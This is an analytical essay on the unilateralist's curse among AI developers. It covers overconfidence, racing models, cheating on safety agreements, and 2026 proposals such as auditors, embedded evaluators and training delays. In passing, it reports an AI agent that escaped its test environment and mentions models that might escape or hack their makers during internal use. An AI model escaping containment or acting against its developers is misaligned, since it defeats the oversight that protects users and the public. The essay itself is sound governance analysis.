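### What a rival's restraint reveals

Developers rarely publish their estimates of a project's value. More often, a developer sees only that its rivals could have gone ahead and have not. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each developer's impression is right 75% of the time. A developer with a favourable impression should put the odds that the project is good at 3 to 1. If a rival would have gone ahead on a favourable impression but didn't, its impression must have been unfavourable, which divides the odds by 3. After four such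 rivals, the odds are 1 to 27, and the chance that the project is good is under 4%.

If the developer believes that its rivals' impressions are right only 55% of the time, each rival's restraint multiplies the odds by 45/55 instead of 1/3. After four rivals hold back, the odds are still about 1.3 to 1, so the developer thinks the project is probably good. It has considered all four decisions but given them little weight because it believes its rivals are poor judges.

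People also neglect such evidence for a reason unrelated to ranking themselves too high. In 2005 the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed cursed equilibrium, in which people correctly predict how often others will act but overlook the link between what others do and what they know. A fully cursed developer would learn nothing about the project from its rivals' restraint and would stay at 75%. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes how theorists represent intermediate cases with a number, χ, that runs from 0 for someone who draws the right inference to 1 for someone who draws none.

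According to *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), people learn from actions they observe but overlook the same information when they have to imagine those actions. This makes it harder to correct for the unilateralist's curse, because a developer has to imagine that everyone else has declined before it knows what they have done. It may learn more easily from its rivals' decisions to decline a project if they announce them.

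Foroughifar (2021), in *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices*, tested whether the source of information matters. Participants guessed which of two boxes a coin toss had selected, after seeing either a ball drawn from that box or only the guess of another participant who had seen such a ball. The two were equally informative as long as the other participant guessed sensibly, but participants neglected the guess more often than the ball. They neglected the guess less when a computer with a known rule made it, and the difference disappeared when they could see the ball it was based on. So developers could make their restraint more persuasive by publishing the test results that led to it.

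Larger collections of experiments confirm that people lean towards their own evidence, but estimates of how far differ. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments in which people saw a private signal and the choices of those before them. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a reply also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, reanalysed mostly the same data using the true reliability of the signals instead of an estimate. They found that participants switched once their signal had a 61% chance of being wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When participants should have followed others, they still earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned. *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian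 Social Learning* (2020) adds that people may have been reluctant to contradict their own signal partly because they had less to gain from doing so. But Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021), in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, had participants state their beliefs one after another and found that a model of overconfidence fitted the results.

A developer can also read too much into restraint. Rivals may lack the computing power for a project, may never have considered it, or may hold back because they understand the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives an example with 15 rational actors whose impressions are right 75% of the time. Each goes ahead on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time, so one actor's restraint lowers the odds that the project is good by only about 8%. If actors always followed their impressions, it would lower them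 by two-thirds. Restraint is the strongest evidence against a project when it comes from a bold developer. In the model with the cautious prior, a calibrated rival declines when its signal is below 1, but one with k = 4 declines only when its signal is below 0.25.

### When each developer nominates itself

Letting the best-informed developer decide works only if the developers agree on which one that is. Suppose five equally accurate developers each go ahead on any signal above zero, and the project has V = −1. The probability of a wrongful launch is 0.159 if one of them decides for all, but it returns to 0.578 if each nominates itself.

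The rule weakens quickly even if most developers are modest. The probability is 0.292 with two self-nominated experts and 0.405 with three. A big advantage of letting the tallest decide is that nobody can sincerely believe they are taller than a rival standing next to them.

Developers could still rely on a single expert but choose it by vote, with each naming the rival it considers the best judge. If all five are equally accurate, the vote picks one of them and the probability is 0.159 again. If one has a precision of 9 and the other four each rank it second after themselves, it gets their four votes and the probability falls to 0.001, so their inflated views of themselves do no harm. But developers might vote strategically, such as for the rival most likely to approve their own plans. They would also have to obey the winner, and Zonca and colleagues' participants gave even clearly better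 advisers less than half the weight.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that actors who can't communicate should go ahead only if a majority of those able to act would vote in favour. They expect this rule to help even when people overestimate how many others share their view, provided the optimists realise that they are unusually optimistic. A developer that overrates its evidence is unlikely to realise this. If it starts out neutral and knows nothing about its rivals' views, a favourable signal makes it expect that most of them saw favourable signals too, so the vote it imagines, unlike a real one, comes out in favour whenever the developer is.

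### When only some developers correct themselves

Suppose that three of the five developers learn to judge their precision correctly, while the other two keep a k of 4. With the cautious prior and V = −1, the three avoid the mistake with a probability of 0.977 each and the two with a probability of 0.894 each. The chance that somebody goes ahead is therefore

1 − 0.977³ × 0.894² = 0.253

| Developers that still have k = 4 | Chance that at least one of five goes ahead wrongly |
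|---|---|
| 5 | 0.428 |
| 4 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.184 |
| 0 | 0.109 |

Humility at three developers lowers the risk by a worthwhile 0.175, to 0.253. Most of the remaining risk comes from the two developers that have not changed. Even if the three humble developers gave up such projects altogether, the risk would fall only to 0.200, because extra caution at one company can't make up for overconfidence at another.

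Each correction also lowers the probability slightly more than the one before, because a developer's restraint has no effect if another developer launches the project anyway. The first correction lowers it by 0.053 and the last by 0.075. The last holdout could therefore do the most good by correcting itself, but it is probably also the developer least likely to think it needs to.

### Shared errors

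The risks described so far are for developers whose errors are independent. Real developers' errors must be partly shared, which makes the group's risk smaller, but overrating their precision multiplies that risk by about as much as it does when errors are independent.

| Errors of the five developers | Chance of a wrongful launch, k = 1 | Chance of a wrongful launch, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.109 | 0.428 |
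| Half shared (correlation of 0.5) | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Identical | 0.023 | 0.106 |

In each row, a k of 4 makes a wrongful launch about four times as likely, so the case against overrating precision does not depend on assuming independence.

Shared errors matter more for how a developer should treat disagreement. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which most people follow the same guru. Anyone who acts against the guru's opinion looks like a lone maverick, even if the others follow many different teachers and all agree that the guru is wrong. The majority relies on one source, so it should count as one opinion.

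This argument can justify going ahead for the developer at +1.5. If its four rivals at −1 all got their estimate from the same flawed test, they count as one rival, and the fair average is (1.5 − 1)/2 = +0.25, the same figure that the developer with k = 4 reached by overrating itself. In this example, going ahead is right if the correlation between the rivals' errors is above 0.56 and the developer's own error is independent of theirs.

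The second condition is harder to meet. A developer that thinks the whole industry suffers from groupthink has to explain why it escaped, even though it hires from the same companies and runs many of the same tests. It might have a good explanation, such as having run a kind of experiment that no rival has tried. Groupthink is a less likely explanation when companies with different outlooks agree. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* mentions that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock puts extra trust in agreement between forecasters who usually disagree. If companies as different in outlook as Anthropic and Meta both judged a system too dangerous, a third company should take that more seriously than the same judgment from two companies that think alike.

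### Better judges and repeated decisions

A developer may really be four times as precise as its rivals. Its k is then 1, and it is right to give its own estimate four times the weight and to go ahead at +1.5 when they are at −1. With the cautious prior, it uses the same bar of 0.25 as a developer of ordinary precision with a k of 4, so an observer could not tell the two apart from a single decision. But its errors are half as large, so its probability of wrongly launching the project when V = −1 is only 0.006, compared with 0.106 for the developer that merely thinks it is that precise.

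We know little from experiments about how well people recognise such differences, because most experiments give everyone equally good information. *Overconfidence and Market Performance* criticises trading research for this, and notes that unequal information would seem to leave more room for overconfidence. Zonca and colleagues varied the quality of the advisers. Their participants gave better advisers more weight, but the increase was much smaller than it should have been. A real expert among the developers would therefore probably get some extra attention from its rivals, but not enough.

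The model also treats the go-ahead as a single decision, whereas a company decides separately whether to fund a system, train it, use it internally and release it. Separate decisions help if the company gathers new evidence at each step and keeps the old. If five developers each decide after four independent signals instead of one, the probability that at least one of them launches the project with V = −1 is 0.031 with k = 1 and 0.081 with k = 4. Good evidence makes overrating both less harmful and less likely to matter, as long as nothing irreversible happens in the early steps, such as a system escaping or being stolen during internal use, before the company decides whether to release it.

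Repeated decisions can also raise the risk of a wrongful launch. A company that turns down a project in January may consider it again in April, with a new team and new test results. If five developers each consider the project four times, looking only at the latest signal each time, there are twenty chances to go wrong. The probability of a wrongful launch is then 0.37 with k = 1 and 0.89 with k = 4. A written record of earlier refusals and the evidence behind them would combine many of these separate chances into one well-informed decision.

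The value of k may also rise over time. Daniel and Hirshleifer report that investors trade more after doing well, and think this is because success makes them more overconfident. If a run of uneventful releases raised every developer's k from 2 to 4 without making anyone's judgment worse, the probability of a wrongful launch on the next harmful project would rise from 0.29 to 0.43.

### Where boldness pays

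People who trust their own evidence too much can be useful to everyone who comes after them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey, explains this with people who choose in turn, each seeing her own signal and the earlier choices. Once the first two have made the same choice, the third sensibly copies them regardless of her own signal, and so does everyone after her. Economists call this an information cascade. If the second person's signal conflicts with the first person's choice, the two cancel out, and she may as well toss a coin. With signals that are right 70% of the time, the first two choices have a 19.5% chance of starting a wrong cascade.

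A slightly overconfident second person follows her own signal instead of tossing a coin. The first two choices then both reflect real evidence, and the probability of a wrong cascade after them drops to 0.09.

*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for people who all underestimate the quality of one another's information. If they underestimate it mildly, each person chooses slightly worse than she could, but her choice reveals more of what she knows, and the group soon settles on the right answer. If they underestimate it severely, they keep following their own signals and the group never settles. If they overestimate it, the whole group can get stuck on the wrong answer. The modest self-preference found in the social learning experiments might therefore help somewhat in an endless line of people making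 similar choices.

In both models, however, a wrong choice harms only the person who makes it, and later people can learn from it. These assumptions fit AI research fairly well. If one company stubbornly pursues an unfashionable way of making AI systems safer, it mostly risks its own money, and its rivals learn from the result. But the assumptions are a poor fit for the launch of a catastrophic system, because one wrong choice harms everyone and there may be no later choices to improve.

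Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. Bostrom and colleagues discuss his case and accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in history, but they suspect that people remember its successes better than its failures. They also suggest that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of boldness. Excessive deference seems an unlikely problem for AI companies, because investors reward them for moving first.

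A developer can also state its view boldly without acting on it alone, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". If a company publishes its own estimate before it hears its rivals' and then leaves the launch to a vote, the others get all the evidence that bold action would have revealed. The company may persuade them if it is right, and the four other developers can still outvote it if it is wrong.

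## Racing and joint restraint when each developer rates rivals lower

Founders who fear AI have usually justified building it by saying that someone worse would build it otherwise. This "better us than them" argument assumes that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part, that it matters who leads, that the company would be a safer leader than whoever would lead in its place, and that its entry speeds up the race only a little. Most of the benefit of entering depends on the company being the safer leader, and a developer that overrates its own judgment gets that premise wrong.

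### The arithmetic of entering

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% risk that it would cause a catastrophe if it led, and a 20% risk for each of its rivals. If it stays out, the world's risk is 20%. If it enters, it has a one-third chance of leading, so the risk becomes

1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 20% = 16.7%

By the developer's own figures, entering lowers the risk by 3.3 percentage points. But entering also adds to the racing, because one more company bids for chips and researchers and the others have another reason to hurry. If this adds 2 points to everyone's risk, the developer believes it is lowering the world's risk by 1.3 points overall. If it is really as risky as its rivals, the 3.3-point gain is zero and it is raising the risk by 2 points.

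A developer can allow for the chance that it is no safer than the others. If racing adds 2 percentage points of risk, the developer should enter only if its credence in the 10% figure is at least 0.6 (2 divided by 3.3). At most one of the three developers can be half as risky as the other two, so by the limit for a common prior, all three can reasonably have a credence of 0.6 at most a third of the time.

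The argument also leads too many companies to enter. Suppose one company is already building AI with a risk of 20%, and four groups of founders each conclude that they would be safer. One group is right and has a risk of 10%, while the other three are as risky as the existing company. If all five are equally likely to lead, the average risk is 18%. But if each newcomer intensifies the race enough to add one percentage point, the total is 22%, which is higher than the 20% risk if nobody had entered.

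The third premise is about the rival that a newcomer displaces, not the average rival, so a newcomer that is safer than average can still do harm. Imagine two rivals that are equally likely to lead, a careful one with a risk of 8% and a careless one with a risk of 32%. A newcomer with a risk of 10% gains a one-third chance of leading. If that chance comes entirely from the careless rival, the world's risk falls from 20% to 12.7%. If it comes entirely from the careful rival, the risk rises to 20.7%. The second case is a real possibility, because a company with a reputation for safety probably hires people who would otherwise have made a rival more careful.

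The first premise, that AI is coming anyway, was probably true for any small group of founders ten years ago. It is weaker for today's leading companies, which could change the pace if they acted together. In his November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the opposite view in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). It wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Development would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

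### When the claim is true

Some developer has to be the most careful, and its entry may well be good for the world. This is most likely if it displaces a careless rival, does little to speed up development and makes the others safer. Amodei relies heavily on this last effect, which he calls a "race to the top". Rivals can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff. He concludes that a company run this way could leave the world at less risk than if the company did not exist.

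In the example of a developer with a 10% risk, suppose its influence lowers its rivals' risk from 20% to 18%. Its entry then lowers the world's risk by 4.7 points, or by 2.7 after subtracting the 2 points that racing adds. If the developer were no better than its rivals and all of them ended up at 18%, the 2-point reduction would exactly offset the risk added by racing. So the race to the top can justify part of the case for entering without any claim to superior judgment, as long as the practices that spread reduce the danger.

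Amodei admits a tension in this strategy, because a leading company does more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its idea of the "top" is still far from safe enough. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that the strategy has some effect without the lead, though a weaker one. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead and keep part of the benefit.

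### A model of the race

So far, the harm from racing has been an assumed number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up. Each of n teams has a capability c, which varies at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

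A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all the teams choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and it values winning at se more than letting a rival win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

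se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams are completely safe. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include self-ratings, but they are easy to add. Suppose that no team minds who wins (e = 0), but each believes its rivals' precautions work less well than its own. It thinks that a rival's AI would succeed with a probability of only s(1 − δ), where δ is the discount it applies to its rivals. It then values its own victory at sδ more than a rival's, so δ takes the place of e in the formula. With µ = 1, the results are:

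| Discount each team applies to its rivals (δ) | Chance of disaster, three teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Distrust alone can make these teams race, even though they all want the same outcome and are equally competent. Slight distrust does no harm without enmity, but it can be dangerous when there is some. With five teams and an enmity level (e) of 0.2, there is no risk of disaster. If each team also discounts its rivals by a quarter, the risk is 50%. The race can seem to confirm the distrust, because each team sees that its rivals have cut their precautions and may overlook that it has done the same.

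The model has a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release many systems and can learn from one another's failures, so its percentages are not forecasts. Its most surprising result is that knowing more about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With five teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60% if nobody knows any team's capability, 72% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if everyone knows everyone's. Teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have more reason to cut corners.

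### Why breaking an agreement can look responsible

The obvious way out of a race is to agree on precautions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the usual obstacle, which is that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing.

Overrating oneself creates a further obstacle to joint restraint. Suppose three developers are equally likely to lead, and each poses a true risk of 20%, which agreed precautions would lower to 15%. Each wrongly thinks it is half as risky as the others, with a risk of 10% without the precautions and 7.5% with them. It therefore expects the overall risk under the agreement to be (7.5 + 15 + 15)/3 = 12.5%. But it would estimate the risk at only 10% if it secretly broke the agreement and was certain to lead as a result.

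The developer would think cheating lowered the risk by 2.5 percentage points when it really raised the risk from 15% to 20%. Cheating would look beneficial to the developer whenever it gave the developer more than an even chance of leading. Because such developers would believe their cheating helped everyone, an agreement between them needs someone else to judge whether they are keeping it.

### Who judges, and who can overrule the judge

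A group of developers could rely on votes, triggers fixed in advance, outside auditors, evaluators who work inside the companies, or a public authority. The main proposals and actions of 2026 include versions of all of these except votes.

| Proposal or action | Who judges | Can the developer overrule the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research | Anthropic | Yes |
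| OpenAI's shared limits on capability | Not specified | Not specified |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by each company, and a board committee | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Outsiders with inside access | Yes, but they can report problems |
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | A body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government | At first |
| Amodei's proposed law | The government | No |

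The law may explain the lack of votes by developers on one another's products. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He was presumably thinking of competition law, since rivals that held such votes could look like a cartel.

A trigger fixed in advance can eliminate the effect of overconfidence if it depends on a raw test result. In the earlier example with a cautious prior, a rule that requires a signal above 1 would stop developers with a k of 4 from using their lower threshold. The chance that at least one of five wrongly goes ahead would fall from 0.428 to 0.109. The rule works only if developers can't rewrite it or repeat the test until they get a passing result.

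Anthropic's 14-day wait requires even less judgment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company will wait that long after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models. Anthropic decides which models meet that description and can end the experiment at any time, but once the wait applies to a model, nobody has to estimate how dangerous that model is.

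The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these steps would gain. Its figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

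By contrast, the group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic loses little progress because research continues during the delay. The delay is still good evidence that the company will give up some speed for safety.

OpenAI responded to Amodei's November essay the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But it does not say where the first limit should be,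 who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A developer can't easily explain away a perplexity score, but somebody still has to decide which safeguards are enough. If each company decided for itself, overconfident ones would pass every threshold early. Companies could also use published scores to see how close their rivals were, and that knowledge made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' example. The added danger may be acceptable, because nobody can enforce a limit on capability without measuring it. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors could presumably check compliance with such a cap without agreeing on how dangerous any model is.

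### Auditors, evaluators and governments

The White House accord, which Trump described as "morally binding", relies on auditors. According to Basu, it sets out four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. In December the six signatories agreed on dates. Each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards are due a month later, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

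The audits may also fail to correct for a developer's overconfidence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This should catch a model that hacks a company against its makers' wishes. But if the designers wrongly believe that a capability is safe to release, the model can work as intended and still cause a disaster. To catch that mistake, an auditor would have to assess the danger independently.

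Amodei's embedded evaluators would be better placed to do so. His September essay proposed giving outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has begun working with such evaluators. They can embarrass the company by reporting what they find, but Amodei does not describe them as having the power to stop it.

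A public authority could have that power. In July 2026 Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* says the body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding. In his November essay, Amodei went further, proposing that the government be able to block releases and internal training if a system poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland thinks officials will have to make disputed decisions because the science of assessing these risks is so immature, but considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

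The staff petition "Pacing the Frontier" does not specify who should decide whether to slow AI development. Its signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,200, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition, and according to Axios he wants government, rather than any one company, to make the decision to slow down. His position is consistent with OpenAI's call for shared limits, but it will bind the company only once a government has the power to impose a slowdown and uses it.

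### Would joint decisions stop valuable mavericks?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of an American missile attack was false. The post also argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from social disapproval to prison, and don't need more.

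Petrov is a poor example here because he prevented harm by not passing on an alarm, and a rule requiring joint approval for a launch would still let anyone refuse to launch. Semmelweis and Tubman acted against the views of those around them, but neither could have caused a worldwide catastrophe by being wrong. A rule for AI could avoid restricting such people by covering only systems that could do enormous and irreversible harm.

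The post accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution. It argues that people in those areas already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals acting alone play only a small part. Neither point fits AI well, because developers disagree about the danger and several leading ones were founded by people who said they wanted to protect the world from it.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) suggests that boldness is more acceptable when later checks can catch mistakes or when failure does little damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for development, because later trials are designed to find its dangers. Society can also benefit from overoptimistic entrepreneurs, most of whom fail without much harm to others. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most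 for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he expected future AI to involve all three. By this reasoning, a reliable outside check before release would let AI developers be bolder in their early research.

### Would equal votes waste expertise?

If one developer really is the best judge, giving its estimate the same weight as everyone else's discards information. Suppose again that it has a precision of 9, four rivals each have a precision of 1, and a project has V = −1. The table compares ways of using their estimates when their errors are independent.

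| Rule | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | 0.50 |
| Majority vote | 0.014 |
| Plain average of the five estimates | 0.007 |
| Average weighted by true precision | 0.0002 |

Treating developers equally wastes expertise, but most of the benefit comes from deciding jointly at all. Averaging their estimates works better than a vote because a developer that sees great danger counts for more than one with mild doubts. But an average is easier to manipulate, since a developer could exaggerate its estimate.

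Letting developers set their own weights would not help if each claimed a precision of 9, because the result would again be the plain average. Weights should come from scored forecasts on the same questions. Until there are enough of those, equal weights are a reasonable default, and the expert can still show the others its evidence before they decide.

### Can outsiders judge well enough?

Outsiders usually know less than a developer about its systems, but they can check its judgment without replacing it. Projects could require approval from both the developer and an outside judge.

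Suppose five developers each have a precision of 1 and a regulator has a precision of 0.5. The regulator would wrongly approve a project with V = −1 with probability 0.24, compared with 0.159 for any one developer. The chance that at least one developer approves the project is 0.578. If the regulator must also approve it, and its error is independent of theirs, that chance falls to 0.578 × 0.24 = 0.139. Even a poorly informed regulator thus removes about three-quarters of the risk. But it also blocks 24% of projects with V = +1, which is a good reason to improve its information, for example by giving it the reports of embedded evaluators.

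This protection disappears if a developer captures the regulator, so that the regulator serves the developer's interests. If the regulator always repeats the most optimistic developer's opinion, the risk stays at 0.578. If there is an even chance of such capture, the risk is 0.36.

Capture is a serious concern for several of the 2026 arrangements. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor may want to be hired again. Armstrong describes a milder form of the problem in research on dangerous flu viruses, where scientists relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with priorities close to their own. Governments are not automatically independent either. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, whose administration oversees the accord. This is a reason not to depend on a single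 judge, though it doesn't show that the donation influenced the accord's terms.

A public body could assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fund, so that no auditor depended on pleasing one client. Amodei's proposed law would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks liability alone would not be enough. If there were several independent judges, a company would have to capture more than one of them.

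### Does restraint leave the field to the confident?

If only humble developers accept limits, the most confident ones may end up in the lead. This objection is serious, because even if three of five developers corrected their overconfidence, the other two would account for most of the remaining risk. But it assumes that the developers that hold back are safer than those that don't. If a developer with a risk of 10% leaves a race against two rivals with a risk of 20% each, the average risk rises by 3.3 points. If the developer is no safer than its rivals, leaving doesn't raise the average and makes the race less intense. A company that cites this objection to justify carrying on is using the "better us than them" argument again.

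A developer can also show restraint without leaving the race. If a six-week training delay sets a company's progress back by only days, it gives rivals little advantage. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, "at a real competitive cost". It still stayed at the frontier. Longer pauses would give rivals a larger advantage, which is why both companies want rules that also bind their rivals.

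Such rules would have to apply beyond the United States. The six signatories of the White House accord are all American. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei wants international coordination too, but he also wants to keep restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. If Chinese and American developers each doubt that the other would keep an agreement, both sides will need inspectors they can trust.

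Until then, a developer could promise to obey an outside judge as soon as its main rivals do. It would not have to hold back while rivals went ahead, or admit that its judgment is worse than theirs. A company that believes it is the safest should welcome this deal, because it would expect a competent judge to restrain its rivals more often than itself. It might still refuse because it distrusted the proposed judge, but others could then expect it to name one it would accept.
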